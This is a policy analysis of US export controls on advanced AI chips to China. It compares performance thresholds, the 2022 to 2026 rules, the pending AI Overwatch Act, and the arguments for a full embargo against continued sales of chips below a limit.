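# Chip export thresholds or a full embargo: which better slows China's frontier AI development

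## What the US rules control and where the line has stood

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models in data centres. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. US officials have defended the restrictions by arguing that the chips would help China's military and intelligence services and would help Chinese developers catch up at the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any AI model has reached.

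People who accept both grounds still disagree about how much to withhold. Some want a full embargo, under which Chinese-headquartered companies could buy no data-centre AI chips, in China or abroad. Others would allow sales within a limit. The limit could be a lagging threshold, which is a performance ceiling that rises to stay a set distance behind the best US chips, or a compute ratio cap, which restricts sales so that total US computing power (the number of chips, weighted by the performance of each) stays a chosen multiple of China's.

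US policy has differed from all of these designs. For most of the period it has been a fixed performance limit, which officials have changed several times, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

### What an AI chip does

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, divides the work of AI chips into training and inference. To train a model, the chips repeatedly run vast amounts of data through the weights, measure the errors and adjust the weights to reduce the errors. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip can do thousands of those multiplications at once.

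Training is limited mainly by how fast chips can do arithmetic and by the links between them, since thousands of chips have to work on one model and keep exchanging results. Inference is often limited by memory speed, because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data quickly.

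A training run requires a certain number of operations, and a developer can reach that total with a few fast chips or many slow ones. On paper, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have the same computing power as about 67,000 of its much slower H20s. In practice, the H20s would cost more to house, power and wire together, and would lose more time to communication between chips. But limiting each chip's speed without limiting the number sold makes computing power more expensive but doesn't cap how much a buyer can get.

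### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants the licences. Commerce can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This authority has allowed the export limits to change often.

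A performance threshold determines which chips need a licence, rather than banning them outright. A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold applies to BIS, describing the chip, the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides together with other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. How BIS reviews applications matters as much as the threshold. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it judges each application on its merits and can attach conditions.

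The rules set two thresholds. A company can freely sell chips below the lower one. It can apply for a license to sell chips above the upper one, but will probably be refused. Officials choose what to license between the two, and until January 2026 that middle range hardly existed for powerful chips going to China.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The export regulations define it in the entry for advanced chips on the Commerce Control List, number 3A090:

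TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Most AI chips can work with several number formats, and the rule uses the one that gives the highest result.

Nvidia's specifications already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so anyone working from them can skip the doubling. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The rule multiplies by bit length so that a company can't lower a chip's score by quoting a different format. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, 3,958 trillion, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in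 the data, but the regulation counts the ordinary, "dense" rate.

The same calculation for the H20 gives 296 × 8, or about 2,400. For the B200, which belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's Hopper, it gives 4,500 × 8, or 36,000.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could make small dies that each fall below the TPP limit, and a buyer could combine many of them. The H200's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

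| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 22 | about 8,000 |

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which the last column shows. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than four-fifths of its memory bandwidth. That makes it a badly weakened chip for training but a fairly good one for inference.

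### The line from 2022 to 2025

A crude way to place each rule between open sale and full embargo is to compare the TPP of the best Nvidia chip a Chinese company could lawfully buy with that of a leading Nvidia chip on the US market at the time.

| Period | Best Nvidia chip open to Chinese buyers | Leading Nvidia chip in the US | Share of TPP | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | A100 | 100% | Open sale |
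| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, then H800 | A100, then H100 | 100%, with slower links | Close to open sale |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | H100, then B200 | 15%, then 7% | Low threshold |
| April to July 2025 | None of note | B200 | Close to zero | Close to full embargo |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | B200 | 7% | Low threshold |
| Since January 2026 | H200, by licence | B200 | 44% | High threshold with a quantity cap |

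The October 2022 rule covered only chips that both scored 4,800 or more on what was effectively the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of about 5,000 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a version of the newer and far faster H100 with its links slowed in the same way.

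Both chips were legal and kept their full arithmetic speed for AI work. The H800's TPP, the measure the government later used, was about 15,800, the same as the H200's. For part of 2023, Chinese companies could therefore buy without a licence a chip as fast by that measure as the H200, whose sale became a national controversy at the end of 2025, though the H200 has more and faster memory. The 2022 rule was close to open sale with a handicap on very large clusters, although it had looked strict when it came out.

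In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and brought in performance density. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of three conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more with a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 or more

The A800 and H800 failed on the first. Nvidia then produced the H20, which Khawam describes as designed specifically to fall below the thresholds. That is probably right, because the chip falls just under both. Its TPP is 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400, and its density is 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2.

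This time, though, Nvidia had to give up most of the chip's speed to fit under the limit. What a chipmaker must give up to comply matters in judging any threshold. The 2022 rule failed because chipmakers could comply by giving up something most buyers could do without. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed itself, so chipmakers had to reduce it to comply. The rule did not limit memory, and officials turned to that gap next.

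In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. It left the TPP limit alone and reached the chip through its memory and link speeds instead. Very little of use for frontier AI was then on lawful sale to Chinese data centres, so for a few months US policy came close to a full embargo. It didn't last long enough to test anything. About three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts. (Beijing's own discouragement of H20 purchases came next, and complicates any reading of what the return of the chip achieved.)

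The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The decision also covered AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. According to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chips at or above either limit stayed under the presumption of denial, which keeps out the B200 and its successors.

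*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, joins the two limits with "or", while Morgan Lewis uses "and". The difference doesn't affect the chips in dispute, because the H200 is under both limits, the MI325X is just under both (its TPP is about 20,900), and the B200 is over both. McGuire also says the newly eligible chips are 13 times as powerful as those previously allowed. That figure is consistent with comparing 21,000 to 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the 2023 rule could apply. The H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the chip Chinese companies had actually been buying.

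A chip under the limits still has to satisfy a long list of conditions. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the model was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out
- total shipments to China and Macau stay within 50% of what the exporter has shipped of that product for use in the United States
- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers
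- the chips will not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and the buyer checks its own customers, including those who would use the chips over a network
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested each shipment and confirmed the chips' performance

The first condition responds to the history above by barring companies from using this route for a new chip made just for China. That rules out another H800, even one within the limits. The laboratory test has a similar purpose, since it means BIS does not have to trust the manufacturer's specification.

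The 50% condition is the first limit on quantity in the sequence. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), from another law firm, Mayer Brown, describes it as a limit on total TPP shipped, while Morgan Lewis says that exporters may count either units or performance. For a single chip model, the two methods give the same result. The condition ties Chinese sales of a product to American sales of the same product, so the Chinese allowance would grow if American companies bought more H200s. It is not a compute ratio cap, because it takes no account of either country's total computing power.

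The softer review applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre in Singapore, or if the chip would be re-exported from a third country. A separate rule of November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. US policy since January has therefore been a fairly high threshold inside China and close to an embargo for Chinese-owned data centres everywhere else.

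The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the 25% charge that the president imposed on 14 January is a tariff on imports. It works because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Importers pay the tariff when the chips enter the country, and the chips then go through the laboratory before leaving for China. According to Mayer Brown, the tariff covers two bands. The first, which includes the H200, is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second, which includes the MI325X, is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, a range so narrow that it effectively singles out that chip. Imports for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt. Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether the arrangement is legal.

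Judged by TPP alone, the rule moves well back towards open sale. In practice, its effect depends on how BIS reads the certifications. McGuire argues that a faithful reading would block most or all exports, because memory and other components are so scarce that almost any chip made for China plausibly delays an American order. A loose reading would allow very large numbers of exports. This seems right, so nobody can tell from the rule's text alone how much computing power China will get. BIS did approve sales in large numbers, but Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling H200s to China.

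The rule also has no mechanism for raising its limits, so the threshold is fixed rather than lagging. The H200 is a serious chip at 44% of a B200, but it is a smaller share of Nvidia's Rubin generation, which is now on sale. As American chips improve, a fixed threshold gets closer to an embargo unless officials raise it. McGuire worries that they will, because having once accepted that older chips may go to China in proportion to American sales, they could apply the same formula to Blackwell.

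### The AI Overwatch Act and the law in December 2026

In early December 2026 the January rule was still the law, and Commerce could still change it alone, but Congress was close to taking part of that power away. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that week that all the lawmakers whose approval was needed had now agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The bill would also include two companion measures, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so inclusion greatly improves the measures' chances of becoming law.

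*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the House-passed defence bill had no comparable chip provisions, so whether any become law depends on the negotiated text. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said on 3 December that the text might come out over the weekend. Negotiators were still arguing over funding for the war with Iran.

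Earlier versions of the Act are public and share the same structure. The two fullest are the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, and the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered for the House defence bill in June. Both sort data-centre chips into two tiers.

Commerce would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 21. The density test catches chips that have been cut down to get under the 21,000 limit. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000, but its density would still be about 22. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the much lower limits in the three conditions of October 2023 would apply.

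Khawam slightly overstates the effect of that last provision in concluding that companies could no longer design future chips around the rules. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density would still escape the ban, just as the H20 escaped the 2023 rule. The Act would hold all new designs to the 2023 line, while older products would get the more generous one.

The other tier, "covered" chips, includes nearly everything else useful in an AI data centre, including any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20, at 4,000, is covered. Commerce could license these chips, but would have to send the application to Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Under the House text, Congress could stop the sale by joint resolution. The Senate bill as introduced required the notice and the wait but lacked that clause. The difference is modest in practice, because a president who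 wanted the sale could veto the resolution.

#### Is the Blackwell ban permanent?

Reports conflict on how long the ban on the fastest chips would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the updated Act would ban the most advanced chips permanently.

In the April and June texts, the ban has no end date, but Commerce may not revise the technical limits until 24 months after it delivers a national AI strategy to Congress. Even then, a revision requires a majority vote of an interagency committee and a finding of no harm to national security. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Senate was shortening the ban "from two years to 18 months". The only two-year period in the April text that fits is the restriction on revisions. If the senators shortened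 that, both accounts could be right, since the ban would have no end date but Commerce could start loosening it after 18 months.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the office of the sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, is evidence against this reading. It describes the Senate version as extending the president's existing prohibition for 18 months, which suggests that the ban would expire. Only the final text can settle the question. Even if the ban expired, the market would not open, because Blackwell chips would fall back under Commerce's presumption of denial.

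#### Does it leave the H200 on sale?

Every version of the AI Overwatch Act made public so far would allow H200 sales to China under licence. The H200 counts as a covered chip, not a restricted one, because its TPP of 15,800 is under 21,000, its density of 19.4 is under 21, and Nvidia was selling it long before 2026. Banks' office said in July that the Senate version would write the H200 rule into law, and Eastland's sources said that the Act had changed little in the final negotiations. Unless the final text differs significantly, the Act would set a threshold almost exactly where the administration had already put it. Its main effect would be to stop a later administration from allowing Blackwell sales on its own authority.

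Congress has considered a stricter limit. The GAIN AI Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) that September, would have given American buyers priority and stated a policy of denying export licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or above. That policy would have covered the H200, whose TPP is about three times that threshold. The bill passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

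The new Act could still work like an embargo, at least for a time. The April and June texts cancel all existing licences for covered chips and require Commerce to refuse new ones until 14 days after it delivers the AI strategy. They set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could end the freeze soon by delivering it quickly or keep the freeze in place indefinitely by withholding it.

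After the freeze, Commerce would have to certify for each licence that the sale does not harm national security, support China's military even indirectly, or reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power. The last condition follows the same idea as a compute ratio cap but sets no number. On a strict reading, it would rule out almost any large sale, since every chip that goes to China narrows the ratio a little.

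## The case for a full embargo

Supporters of an embargo start from that narrowing ratio. They hold that China is short of computing power and little else, so that even an old AI chip does more for Chinese developers than its sale does for the United States. Their argument has five steps:

1. Computing power is the input to AI that China lacks most.
2. China can't make enough chips of its own to fill the gap soon.
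3. Older chips, in large enough numbers, can do frontier work.
4. China will replace imported chips with its own as fast as it can, whatever Washington sells.
5. So each chip sold is a net gain to Chinese AI.

The first three claims are factual, the fourth is a forecast of how a government will behave, and the fifth is meant to follow from the other four. The case for a ban also requires a judgement about risk, namely that the gain to Chinese AI would hurt the United States more than the chip sales would help it.

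### Who would ban what

Most of the people who make this argument would ban less than its logic suggests. From the widest ban to the narrowest:

- American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from a conservative think tank, would stop Chinese entities and their shell companies from buying or renting any data-centre chip. The ban would extend to any other chip with a TPP above 4,800, with a TPP above 2,400 and a density above 1.6, or with fast enough memory or links. It would also cover advanced chipmaking equipment.
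- Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision and close the loopholes that let China "make, buy, or rent" computing power. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. His testimony gives no performance limit.
- Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, oppose sales of the H20 and of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. The two work at the Heritage Foundation, and they name no threshold either.
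- IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, makes the case against selling H200s and H100s in volume. It draws no line of its own.
- McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, defends the limits that applied before the H200 decision, which left the H20 on sale.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sounds like an absolutist. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, quotes her summary of the pending bills, which begins "Don't send chips to China". But the AI Overwatch Act, which she co-sponsors, would ban Blackwell-class chips and leave the H200 open to licensing.

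Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, shows the same mismatch as Warren. He told a House committee in April 2026 that there should be no licences for advanced AI chips to China, "period", and in the next sentence endorsed the same Act. Both probably regard it as the strictest law they can get.

Other members of Congress have proposed low limits instead of a ban. The SAFE Chips Act of December 2025 would have required officials to refuse, for at least 30 months, any chip more powerful than those already allowed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, suggested a moving limit just above the best chip that China can produce at scale. That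 would deny China any great improvement in quality, but Chinese companies could still buy far more chips than their own factories can supply, and quantity is the concern behind the argument for an embargo.

### Short of chips and little else

McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but not in chips. He concludes in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that chip controls are the only US policy able to slow Chinese AI.

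The best evidence that a shortage of chips is holding back Chinese AI comes from Chinese developers. Pottinger told Congress about a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, where Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, because of the shortage of computing power. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, named chip production as the main bottleneck. Smith and Burack quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the problem, but the chip bans were. These developers know what limits their work, though they also have a motive to press the US and Chinese governments for more chips.

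The shortage should also get worse by itself. McGuire reports that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly than that falls behind.

Estimates put China's own chip production far below that of the US. McGuire doubled the highest public estimates of Huawei's output and still got only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power for 2025, with the share falling after that. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, cited an IFP estimate that works out at roughly 1% to 2% of US production for 2026. Steps four and five both depend on this premise, which is a forecast that holds only for a limited time.

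### Why older chips matter

If only the newest chips could train frontier models, a threshold that blocked their export would make a full embargo unnecessary. The dispute with people who favour a threshold is therefore mostly about the third step.

IFP found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, including the top seven, ran mainly on Hopper chips. It estimated that the H200, a Hopper chip, delivers about 70% as much training compute per dollar as the B300, the best Blackwell chip, so a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more. IFP expected the Chinese government to cover part of the difference. For inference, it estimated that the H200 costs about the same as the B300 for many kinds of work and up to five times as much for others.

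Nvidia advertises a far bigger gap, a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell in inference. IFP attributes most of it to the way Nvidia set up the comparison. The Blackwell chips ran a model in 4-bit precision, while the H200s used 8-bit. The test also favoured very large networks of chips, which most work doesn't need. It measured performance per chip, although H200s are cheaper and a buyer can get more of them.

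The 50% figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a weakness IFP acknowledges. The B300 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, three times as fast, but Hopper chips such as the H200 can't. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers at scale, the H200's value for money would fall from 70% to about 20% of the B300's, and matching an American cluster would cost five times as much instead of one and a half times. IFP knew of no frontier company training this way when it wrote.

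The premise is also becoming less true. According to IFP, recent generations of chips have stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, so it expected Hopper to remain relevant through 2026. That year is nearly over, and Rubin is on sale. A buyer can still make up for slow chips with more of them, but this gets more expensive with each American generation. The argument against selling H200s is therefore somewhat weaker than it was when Trump approved the sales, and it now applies more strongly to Blackwell.

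### Will China replace imports anyway?

Embargo supporters think it is unrealistic to expect continued sales to keep China dependent on American chips, as Nvidia and the White House have hoped. Pottinger puts Chinese state support for the chip industry at $145 billion since 2014, plus nearly $70 billion that Beijing set aside in December 2025. He also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that importing Nvidia chips wouldn't weaken the country's resolve and that the purpose was "to catch up better". American Compass sees a pattern from solar panels, batteries and telecoms, in which China acquires a foreign technology, learns to make it, and then drives out the foreign suppliers.

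This is good evidence that Beijing won't give up, but weaker evidence that sales make no difference to how fast China gets there, since a determined government can still lose time if its companies would rather spend their money on Nvidia chips. The historical pattern also fits only loosely, because those industries moved their manufacturing to China, whereas a buyer learns little from a finished H200 about how to run the Taiwanese factory that made it.

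IFP has a better argument, because it doesn't rely on anyone's intentions. Chinese factories can't meet Chinese demand, so Huawei can sell whatever it makes. A company that buys an H200 therefore adds to its stock of chips without reducing Huawei's sales. The conclusion in step five follows only while that shortage lasts.

Selling chips to China shrinks the American lead in computing power almost entirely by adding to a very small Chinese total. Because chips are scarce in America, those sold to China may also come out of American orders, which would make the loss slightly worse. Suppose American companies get 100 units of new computing power in a year and Chinese companies get 5, a ratio of 20 to 1. Selling China another 10 units cuts the ratio to 100 to 15, or about 7 to 1. If those 10 units come out of American orders, the ratio falls to 90 to 15, or 6 to 1.

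### From a net gain to a ban

A net gain to Chinese AI justifies a ban only if it is dangerous enough. Pottinger compares selling China H200s to selling it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. This assumes the gain is that dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Unlike submarine propulsion systems, AI chips have a huge civilian market.

American Compass answers that selling to the civilian market offers no protection. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state draws on private companies' technology for the armed forces, so a promise about who will use a chip provides very little assurance. If that is right, the January rule's certifications can't work, however strictly BIS reads them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the opposite view of the stakes, telling Congress that China already has chips capable of the military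 work in question, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. Both claims could be true, since a country can have enough chips to design weapons but too few to train the best models. Neither side can measure how much the additional models would add to China's military strength.

McGuire also warns that more chips would let Chinese cloud companies build data centres around the world and compete with American providers. When he wrote, he knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

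#### "As large of a lead as possible"

Many supporters of an embargo want the United States to get as far ahead as it can, an aim that dates from the Biden administration. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing as one of a few families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first chip rule followed three weeks later. McGuire thinks the H200 decision effectively ended that policy.

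A government that wants to stay one generation ahead raises its export limit every time American chips improve, so China gets Hopper when Americans have Blackwell, and Blackwell when Americans have Rubin. If the government wants the largest lead instead, it leaves the limit where it is and lets the gap grow. In October 2022, officials set the limit at 4,800 TPP, just below the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. The H100 has more than three times that TPP, and the B200 about seven and a half times.

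McGuire's main complaint about a fixed delay is that American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones, so China would get products further and further beyond what it can make itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, quotes his warning that an 18-month lag would have let Blackwell chips go to China by mid-2026, although no Chinese company planned to match them this decade. Trump has so far refused to sell them.

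Taken literally, the 2022 aim requires a full embargo, because any sale makes the lead smaller than it could be. The Biden administration never imposed one, and allowed sales of first the H800 and then the H20. The aim also doesn't specify how much the United States should give up for a bigger lead, or for how long. Smith and Burack answer part of this by saying that the controls were meant to prolong the American advantage through a critical period of AI development, not to work forever. People who expect superintelligence within a few years think that period is now.

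### Three widths of embargo

| Width | What China loses | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | Purchases of data-centre chips | Rented chips abroad, and its own production with foreign tools |
| Chips and remote access | Rented chips as well | Its own production with foreign tools |
| Chips, remote access, equipment and memory | Advanced chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory as well | What it can make with the tools it has, and smuggled goods |

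Many proponents expect a ban on chip exports alone to fail, because Chinese companies can still rent the chips. US rules long allowed them to use American chips through foreign cloud services. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tougher curbs on advanced AI chip exports*. A cloud provider can cut off access to a rented cluster, but the developer keeps any model it has already trained there.

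The November rule began to close this route. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H200s, so small rentals remain legal. The rule regulates the export of the chips, while the Remote Access Security Act, as The Standard describes it, would give Commerce authority over the renting itself.

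Cutting off both purchases and rentals would leave Chinese factories as the only large lawful source of AI chips, and they would receive a great deal of money as a result. If they could also buy good chipmaking tools, the embargo would help build the industry that the US is trying to stay ahead of. American Compass reports that China accounted for 70% of 2024 sales of deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on silicon, by the Dutch company ASML. These machines are a step below ASML's best, which China can't buy, but Chinese factories have used them to make advanced chips, though with lower yields. American Compass would ban American sales of these tools and their parts and, if allies refused to follow, would use a US rule that covers foreign products containing American technology. McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* likewise ranks controls on equipment and advanced chips among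 the most powerful measures Washington has.

The embargo should also cover memory, which Huawei needs to finish its chips. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make far more processor dies in 2025 than it had memory for. He also points out that every H200 shipped to China contains a type of memory that US rules bar from sale there on its own.

The widest embargo is the most coherent version but the hardest to carry out, because it depends on the Netherlands and Japan. Pottinger complains that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service machines in China in ways that American companies can't. Congress has already softened the MATCH Act somewhat. Eastland reports that the bill would now start with a period of negotiation with allies, and would require toolmakers to get US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than banning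 that work as an earlier version did.

### The Huawei objection

The most common objection is that an embargo would give Huawei a protected home market. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia would have to buy from Huawei, paying for its research and finding the faults in its software, and in time Huawei would be strong enough to sell AI chips everywhere. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated it to Congress on 1 December 2026. David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, made the same case in 2025, saying that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns* (2025).

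Proponents reply that Beijing already protects Huawei's market. It has told companies to stop buying the H20 and restricts foreign chips in critical infrastructure. If Beijing kept out every American chip, an embargo would not protect Huawei any further, but it would not deny Chinese developers anything either. IFP and Smith and Burack avoid this problem by arguing that Beijing blocks only the chips it can replace. But in January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, although China had no chip as good. McGuire had explained Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to bargain for better chips, and he may have been right.

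American Compass also doubts that customers stay loyal to one kind of chip. The leading American labs have learned to run their models on several makers' chips, and Chinese labs could likewise leave Nvidia once they had an alternative.

The better reply is that Huawei has enough customers but is short of factory capacity and memory, which extra orders don't produce. A protected market would therefore raise its prices and profits much more than its output, at least for some years. But this argument depends on the controls on equipment and memory holding. Without them, Huawei could spend the extra profits from a ban on American chips on new factories.

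## The case for selling chips below a limit

People who favour continued sales worry more about Huawei than about the next Chinese AI model. Most of them accept that American chips help Chinese developers, but they think selling the chips is justified to stop China building an industry that could supply China and then the rest of the world. They would limit the help to Chinese developers by holding back the best chips.

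Proposals to sell chips below a limit differ in how they set it. Nvidia and the Trump administration have favoured versions of a lagging threshold. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take the administration's wish to sell as given and ask how to do it with the least harm. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), they propose matching exported chips to those China already makes in quantity and limiting their number with a compute ratio cap. Representative John Moolenaar wants a stricter version of the cap.

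### How sales are supposed to slow Huawei

In July 2025, when the H20 chip was about to go back on sale in China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them, Quartz reported. The same day, David Sacks defended the decision to resume sales as a way to stop Huawei from taking a bigger share of the world market, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

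The case for selling chips below a limit builds on the Huawei objection to an embargo. Chinese developers mostly prefer Nvidia's chips and will keep writing software for them as long as they can buy them, which denies Huawei revenue and feedback. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) therefore recommends selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips.

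Brookings is also concerned that Huawei could win AI customers outside China. Huawei sells phones, laptops and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and future AI services will probably divide their work between such devices and data centres. A country where many people use Huawei devices would have a reason to choose Huawei data centres too, unless American chips were clearly better. Huawei could supply those data centres only if it had chips to spare for export, and at present it can't meet demand in China.

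Sales to China would also pay for American research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the US market alone is too small to support the cost of each new generation of chips. ITIF also opposes the 25% charge on H200 sales because it takes money that Nvidia could have spent on research. The funding argument is weaker while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell to Americans much of what it would have sold to China.

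Jensen Huang has a financial interest in selling chips to China, but his position has been consistent. He was already telling investors in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthened them abroad, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Much of the case for dependence rests on software. A developer usually describes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which has commands for multiplying grids of numbers and adjusting weights. The framework carries out each command with a routine written for the chip being used. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, supplies those routines, along with tools for debugging and speeding up programs.

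Nvidia's CUDA natively supports PyTorch and Google's two main frameworks, which most of the world's AI programmers already know. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, natively supports Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*.

A company that moves from CUDA to CANN can keep its model's design but must replace or retune many of the underlying routines. Leading labs also write their own routines to get more speed from their chips, and these are the hardest to move. The company then has to find the faults, because even a rare error can waste a lot of time and money in a large training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, under government pressure, had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed because of persistent technical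 problems.

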